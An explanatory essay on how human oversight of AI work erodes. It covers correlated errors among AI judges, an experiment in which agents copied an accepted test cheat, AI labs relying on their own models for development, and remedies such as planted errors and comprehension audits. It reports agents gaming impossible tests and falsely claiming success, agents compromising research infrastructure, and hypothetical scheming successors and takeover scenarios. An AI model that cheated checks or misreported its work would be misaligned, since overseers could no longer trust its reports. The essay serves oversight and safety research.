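For nine judges, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

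As a rough guide, with the same correlation between two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors, the second would miss about 45% of what the first missed. The insurer would then send out about 90 wrong decisions instead of 20.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs of judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

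Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges. That comparison favours people, because the correct answers were also defined by a majority of people. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous too, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. In a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were equivalent to two.

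AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from other research on different questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge shared errors, and that switching to the vendors' more advanced versions did not remove them.

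Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers together and separately. Answers with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for writing differently gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the models offer little diversity, even though they come from 20 providers.

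Nearly all these studies used questions with a fixed set of answers. A reviewer reading code or an insurance file can look for evidence and point to a specific fault, which may make shared mistakes less common. An organisation can test whether this is so by giving two reviewers the same planted errors and counting those both miss.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Models that grade answers show self-preference, a tendency to give higher scores to their own answers. This can happen because a model without an answer key has to compare each answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes.

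Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One model gets 70 right, and the judge shares 15 of its 30 mistakes. The judge accepts those 15 and rejects 5 correct answers, so it gives the model a score of 80. A better model gets 90 right. The judge shares 8 of its 10 mistakes and rejects 12 of its correct answers, so it gives this model a score of 86. The better model answers 20 more questions correctly, but its score is only 6 points higher. If a developer used these scores as a reward signal, the model would get no reward for correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong.

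Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend comparing each judge's scores with correct answers separately for every model it grades.

Using a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models were more similar to the judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice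 version of the questions (51% to 41%).

*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a finding by Pombal and colleagues that AI judges' self-preference persists even when they follow fully objective criteria, and that using several judges reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview hardly changed its marks when told that Claude wrote the work. These findings are compatible because a judge that ignores who wrote the work can still share the writer's mistakes.

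Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the pair was less similar at the start. A developer that uses closely related models to label and check its training data may therefore find fewer errors and benefit less from the data.

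### An accepted cheat that other agents copied

AI reviewers' decisions can affect later work as well as the output under review. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test.

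Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The full study covered 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

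An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents that cheated. So models can sometimes recognise faults in others' work that they would commit themselves, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the research on shared errors. But 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Seeing a cheat may not explain all of these cases, since a third of agents in the earlier team experiment cheated with an empty record.

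Corrections worked better when they came early. A warning from an honest agent greatly reduced cheating if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted. Once it did, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. At the insurer, agents that consult files of earlier decisions might likewise keep following a bad one after a nurse overturns it, unless someone also removes it from those files.

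The results varied greatly between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent working from their notes was only slightly more likely to cheat than usual. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was impossible to complete honestly, which is unusual in ordinary work.

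*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports no copying in a small test closer to everyday programming. Mawer put an approved workaround of this kind into a small project and asked Claude Code to fix a failing test, in 200 separate runs with two Claude models. Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments either, so the choice of models may explain the difference. However, none of the 80 runs that had the old workaround in their code removed it. That was reasonable, since the agents had only been asked to fix one test, but it left the accepted fault in the project for the next agent to find.

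In the DeepMind experiment that The Next Web describes, the platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library. Other agents went there for useful techniques and found the false proofs.

### Who checks the checker

If the insurer uses an AI reviewer, it needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong. It could have a third model check the reviewer, but then it would need that model's error rate, and so on. Adding models does not end this regress if they all miss the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a result that averaging does not remove an error common to all evaluators, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores.

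A series of AI reviewers has to end with evidence from outside the models. In mathematics, Lean checks the proof by fixed rules, and a person reads the statement being proved. In breast screening, the evidence is the cancers that doctors find later. At the insurer, nurses can audit a sample of the AI reviewer's decisions, judging each file before they see the AI's verdict.

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the 2,000 wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It then rejects 2,780 drafts and accepts 97,220, of which 200 are wrong. The nurses should sample both groups. Sampling the rejected drafts shows what share are false alarms, here about one in three. In a sample of 1,500 accepted drafts, the nurses would expect about three errors, or about 15 if the reviewer were catching only half of the wrong decisions. At $5 a file, reading those 1,500 costs $7,500 a month, compared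 with $500,000 for reading every draft.

Disagreements between AI reviewers can show nurses where else to look. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, which contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were in items where all the judges agreed. An organisation that sends only disputed cases to people would miss errors like those, so some of the sample has to come from cases where every model agrees.

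AI judges can reduce the human work in an audit, but only up to a point. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. The insurer might get an equally precise estimate from 750 files instead of 1,500, but not from 50. The insurer also needs nurses who can still assess a patient without the model's help, and the AI reviewer leaves them far fewer files to practise on.

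## AI companies that hand development to their own models

AI developers use their models to write training software, run experiments and analyse the results, so the work that people stop checking can be part of the next model. By contrast, a mistake by the invented insurer's model harms a patient first, and reaches the next model only if the company trains on the model's stored decisions. AI developers also use their models to help build the tests for deciding whether a new model is safe to release, and a faulty test can make one model after another look safer than it is.

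These companies also have advantages over the insurer. They employ specialists in how language models fail, and their engineers can often run code to find out whether it works.

### How much of the work the models do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But reviewers have to read all of the code, whatever its quality. If reviewing a colleague's work took an hour a day in 2024, doing it with the same care would now take eight hours.

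Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of the steps organisations go through as they adopt AI. He placed Anthropic on the third step, moving towards the fourth. On the third step, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, automatic reviews do most of the checking and people deal only with the exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

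Writing code is only part of developing a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the output.

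By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. An agent's day and a person's day are not equal amounts of work, but the ratio shows how much more output each person has to keep up with.

OpenAI researcher Selsam (2026) writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He adds, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. Roon thought that people had still been reading the code one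 or one and a half model generations earlier.

These two people's statements don't show what most of their colleagues do, and Selsam wrote his to warn the public about AI. He writes that models have made coding dramatically faster, but that he sees no clear trend yet in harder work such as designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. One outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was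 much of the reason. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment also measured speed, which doesn't show how carefully a company checks its AI's work.

### Steering the work without reading it

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people are still closely involved in its development work. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company had found no significant speed-up in its progress. A month later, its chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI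 betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps with many parts of the work but rarely finishes anything alone.

DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% are hard to compare. A person supervises and approves the work that Claude leads, so DeepMind might well count similar work as needing a person to steer. Steering can also range from an engineer reading the code and finding a mistake to one seeing that the result looks odd and asking the agent to try again.

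OpenAI reports that researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to release a model. This is good evidence that researchers do not simply accept whatever an agent gives them. But Bodkin and colleagues note that a count of interventions does not show whether researchers understand the code or only react when it fails.

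Anthropic's success rates have a similar weakness. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model graded the sessions, counting a success only when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. An engineer who overlooks a mistake doesn't correct it, so the session can still count as a success. Anthropic also cites a year-long fall in how often its staff correct Claude or take over from it. Claude has become better at programming over that time, but corrections would also fall if staff were reading less of its work, as they did at the insurer.

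One Anthropic employee, whom the company quotes, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### A safety assessment that is confident and wrong

AI companies hope that agents will also do more of the alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could end in disaster even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

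Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of models in which an agent works with human researchers to estimate the probability that its successor is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the successor, which helps assess the next model. They assume that the first agent is not scheming, though it may make mistakes or cheat on individual tasks.

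Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear marking criteria, such as proving a theorem or making a program run faster, from "fuzzy" tasks, where even experts can disagree about whether an answer is good. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also wrong in consistent ways. They argue that alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

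An experiment at Anthropic contained both kinds of task. AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. The agents were excellent at raising the score, a task with clear criteria. Deciding what the score meant for real products required judgement, which the researchers could check in this case by trying larger models.

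In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists gave up the widespread nineteenth-century belief that light travels through a substance called the aether after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think such checks on AI safety assessments will be missing when they matter most. If an assessment is wrong, the evidence against it may be the harm the model does after its release.

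Much depends on this premise, which concerns models that do not exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can often easily catch misaligned behaviour in current models, because the models tend to write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. AI companies have also received warnings short of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The disagreement is about whether companies will keep getting such warnings before a disaster as models become more capable.

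### Which mistakes are left after training

According to the argument, if companies train agents with human approval as part of the reward signal, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

This does not necessarily make the research worse. Suppose that 8% of an agent's reports contain an obvious error and another 2% contain a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74% of all errors and miss errors in 2.6% of reports. If training then reduces obvious errors to 1% of reports and leaves subtle ones at 2%, the reviewers catch only 37% of errors, but the share of reports with an uncaught error falls to 1.9%.

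Research gets worse only if training also makes subtle errors more common, for instance by rewarding arguments that sound convincing. If 3% of reports had subtle errors, 2.8% of reports would have uncaught errors, slightly more than before the training. This is plausible, since the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments learned to produce whatever a faulty checker accepted.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that recent models sometimes fake success on programming tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But researchers detected the faking, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in Vaid's experiments with an impossible test. So it is unclear whether the problem is growing, or how common it is in real alignment research.

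Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

Some unfamiliar mistakes are easy to spot, however, as OpenAI's goblins showed. If people and agents make different mistakes, that is also a reason to keep people involved, as it was in medical diagnosis. Human review is most useful when agents make strange mistakes that people can recognise, and it becomes less useful if training removes those and leaves only the mistakes that people overlook.

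People may eventually be unable to review some of the agents' work. A safety argument for a very capable model could depend on concepts that no human researcher understands. No program can check a prediction about a model's behavior the way Lean, a proof assistant, checks a mathematical proof.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to share mistakes, as AI judges do, and may also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each indicate a new model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

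Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is unsafe, and runs ten tests. A safe model would pass them all, and an unsafe one would have a one-in-three chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 530,000.

Now suppose all ten tests depend on one theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, an unsafe model would pass every test. An unsafe model then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten, nearly all of it because the theory may be wrong. After ten passes, the probability that the model is unsafe is about

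(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.1%.

That is roughly 1 in 91, nearly 6,000 times what the company would estimate if it treated the tests as independent. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, which are more alike than human researchers are and can write more papers than people can compare. Agents may also start to design the measures that other agents are trying to score well on, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that uses it.

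Errors in a safety assessment can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The company would then delay a harmless model, which is expensive but not catastrophic. However, a company that wants to release a model has more reason to question an alarming result than a reassuring one, so errors that make a model look safer than it is are probably more likely to go uncorrected. Bowkis and colleagues present all this as a possibility without estimating how likely it is, and no experiment has yet tested the whole sequence.

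### Training agents for work that people can't mark

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. The first is to train them on related tasks that people can mark, and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before it designs a new one. But the company still needs a way to tell whether the new test is good. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent could become very good at predicting their results without learning much about honesty.

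The second is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Many of these methods split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue about an answer, and a person may only need to judge the one point on which their disagreement depends. But some of the easier questions still require judgement, such as how far an experiment on a specially built small model applies to a large one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same assumption. A judge who correctly approved each of the ten papers and then treated them as independent would still arrive at 1 in 530,000.

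Researchers could start testing possible solutions now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research questions that people answered after the agents' training data ends. Researchers could also have non-experts judge difficult work with AI help, then compare their verdicts with experts' verdicts. In another test, one team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team with its own AI assistance could try to find them.

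They also propose a way to reduce how much people have to read. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The better its predictions, the better the condensed version. A company could simply ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

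### From a wrong assessment to a loss of control

A wrong safety assessment leads to catastrophe only if the model is dangerous and the company's other defences also fail. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the route to harm is over-reliance on AI, which could already have weakened those defences and so let a later model do harm they would have stopped. The paper also says that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

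Anthropic warns that if AI systems develop their successors by themselves, today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It stresses that AI has not reached this stage. It also considers the opposite outcome, in which models discover better alignment methods than people have or, failing that, are wise enough to halt development.

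Misalignment would compound only if each model passed on at least as much as it inherited, even after the company's corrections. Nobody has measured whether this happens in commercial models. The hidden errors in Rajput and colleagues' simulation did not grow, so compounding is possible but not the default.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a gradual loss of control across a whole society. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but what people can measure often differs from what they want. A police force might want less crime but measure reported crimes and complaints. In Christiano's scenario, automated systems first improve such figures by doing useful work, and later by hiding failures and manipulating people. The figures keep improving while people understand less and less of what the systems do, and people may never all agree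 that something has gone wrong. The second half of the essay describes AI systems that seek power and behave well only as long as it serves them, but the argument about unchecked mistakes does not depend on such systems.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), focus more on why institutions serve people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so they have reason to consider what people want. If AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. This could happen even if every AI system did its job correctly.

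These failures therefore need different remedies. Accurate safety assessments would prevent the failure Bowkis and colleagues describe, and checking official figures against reality would help against the first half of Christiano's scenario. Neither would do much about the failure Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the output may contain no errors to find.

### Which errors companies would notice

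Companies would probably notice many serious errors before they accumulated. If a mistake in Claude's training code made the next model worse at programming, its scores would drop and engineers would look for the cause.

Test scores do not reveal faults that leave performance intact, such as the error that gave reward code access to models' reasoning. A fault in a safety test can even improve the results that managers see. Selsam expects measures of alignment to "go up like every other benchmark", whether or not the models are aligned. He mainly means models that recognise when they are being tested, but a measure can also mislead if agents optimise it without knowing it is flawed.

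Better models may also find faults that earlier models and people left behind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Models can sometimes improve on researchers' judgement too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, and had its models suggest what to do at each one. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always deferred to the model would therefore do better in some situations and worse in others.

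A new model is least likely to find the faults it shares with the old one. If both have learned the same mistaken idea of what a safe model looks like, the new model will probably approve the old one's tests.

Competition gives companies another reason to fix their mistakes, because customers can complain about an unreliable product, as Claude's users did, or leave it. But customers don't punish faults they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or faults that mainly harm others, such as the insurer's patients. They also can't avoid a fault by switching if every competing model shares it. And customers have no practical way to test whether a company's safety assessment was right.

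Competition also rewards speed. Chan and Huamani point out that METR found Anthropic developing its models about twice as fast while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic has written that more time would probably be good for the world, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious companies catch up. A company in that position will find it hard to let human review delay its work for long.

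Small failures may still give companies time to react, as OpenAI's did in July. A company can also restrict one model without stopping everything else. In August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI limited it to more secure research environments. The following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

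Such warnings are less likely for dangers that appear only when a model gains an ability its predecessors lacked. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training. Earlier studies that assumed no model could do this would all become unreliable at once, even if they had been right about every previous model.

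## Ways to keep checking alive

Reviewers can lose attention or skill, companies can lose track of what their staff understand, and nobody may know which training examples came from a faulty model. These problems need different remedies. Airports and airlines have used some of these remedies for decades, but others are only proposals.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airports already measure detection rates by planting fake threats. They use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the security officer reports the item, the software reveals that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU regulation, officers who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before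 they return to screening.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether these scores predict real performance. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at one European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of those items. An officer whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test.

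This is good evidence that planted errors can identify weaker reviewers and show whether a team is getting worse. They are less useful for estimating how many real threats get through, because officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Some planted images are easy to recognise as fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them, about a third were rated unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Officers can score well on such images by looking for oddities instead of weapons.

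Scoring one person fairly also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per officer were enough to compare officers roughly. An employer would need more than 200 on average before using the score to send someone for retraining. Suppose a nurse at the invented insurer reviews sixty files a day and one file in thirty contains a planted error. Collecting 100 results would take ten weeks. A team of ten nurses would produce 100 results in a week, so the insurer could track the team's detection rate much more closely than any one person's.

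Planted errors can also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In an eye-tracking experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Planting extra targets, with feedback, raised the share of the other rare targets they found from 68% to 76%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, where all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. Their eye movements suggest this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often.

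Planting only misread dosages would therefore probably not help an insurer's nurses notice that a file leaves out who is at home. The insurer would have to keep adding new kinds of error as its audits found them, and remove each planted error before the file reached a patient or the training data.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people missed more rare targets if they were told after every case whether they had been right. The feedback probably kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Telling nurses about the planted errors they missed may therefore work better than confirming every correct approval.

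Reviewers also have to act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right. An employer should therefore count how many planted errors reviewers correct, as well as how many they doubt.

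### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to protect attention is to use design features called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

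When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its explanation right away removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. Forcing also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who answered the same questions without AI were right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

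Across all the meals, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that forcing made people roughly five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. If that loss is real, forcing is worthwhile only where errors are common or very harmful. With a model that is wrong in 2% of files, a gain of 19 points on those files would add 0.4 points to overall accuracy, while a loss of five points on the rest would subtract 4.9.

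Users may also resist these designs. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated them as more complex, though they were not significantly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78). However, people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore reject the version that helps users catch the most errors. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs gave more help to people who enjoy thinking hard, although these people may need it least.

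Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias in some settings. Better explanations are not an easy substitute, since *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

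### Shorter shifts and fewer files

Short shifts can give tired reviewers a rest, which planted errors and forcing do not. Airports rotate their staff, and officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, one study found that detection by officers under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. This evidence supports short shifts, but it does not compare rotation schedules.

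Employers could also limit the number of decisions people make instead of the time they spend checking. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer planted commands once they had answered 50 or more permission requests, which suggests a cap below 50. But fatigue may not explain the whole drop, so a company would need to test whether a cap helps.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in other fields to recommend breaks, shared shifts and rotation between AI-assisted and unaided work. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that punish careful reading, and to choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. They have not tested this combination of measures on people who oversee AI agents. Employers could watch for falling review times as a sign of fatigue, but this is workplace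 surveillance, and reviewers could avoid detection by leaving a file open without reading it.

If the nurses can read only a tenth of the files properly, the insurer can send them the riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest, so it still learns how often the model is wrong. If it asks them to skim every file instead, the review won't be careful and the error rate won't be reliable.

### Regular work without AI

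Pilots have faced the loss of manual skill for longer than people in most professions, because autopilots do most of the flying on airline routes. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, after an analysis of flight data found a rise in manual handling errors. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

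An experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, published in 2014, shows that such practice should cover the thinking a task requires. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument, all of which manual flying requires.

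If the same is true of nurses, they will get worse at judging whether a patient can manage at home long before they forget how to fill in an assessment form. Practice should then start from the hospital's notes, with no draft or AI summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work like this, but they have not measured how much reviewers need. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much is needed either, since one found a drop in unaided performance and another did not.

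A monthly audit of 400 random files could also give the insurer's nurses practice, if they assessed each file from scratch before seeing the model's decision. The insurer would also gain human-checked examples for later use. Even if each full assessment cost $20 in nurse time, the audit would cost only $8,000 a month.

One advantage of a simulator over this arrangement is that the instructor knows which instrument has failed. Nobody knows in advance which of the 400 patients should have stayed in hospital, so two nurses who disagree may both have a reasonable case. Some of the practice should therefore use old files where the insurer already knows what happened to the patient.

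### Questioning the people who approved the work

General skill is not enough if nobody understands the particular piece of work. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to detect such gaps in understanding at AI companies. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusions. A single contribution may include the work of hundreds of AI agents. The auditors study the code and records, then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results.

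The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about ninety minutes. Staff can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors ask questions to check that staff thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for the team's decisions, and that they have a good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results. Different people can answer different questions, but somebody must be able to answer each important one. Nobody has to explain why the finished model behaves as it does internally, since researchers in general cannot.

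The auditors give one of three grades:

- A pass means that the team understands every part the auditors examined well enough.
- A conditional pass means that the team has a gap in a less important part and a deadline for closing it.
- A failure means that the team has a serious gap in an important part. One critical gap is enough.

After a failure, the company must pause both internal and external releases of every system that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected versions.

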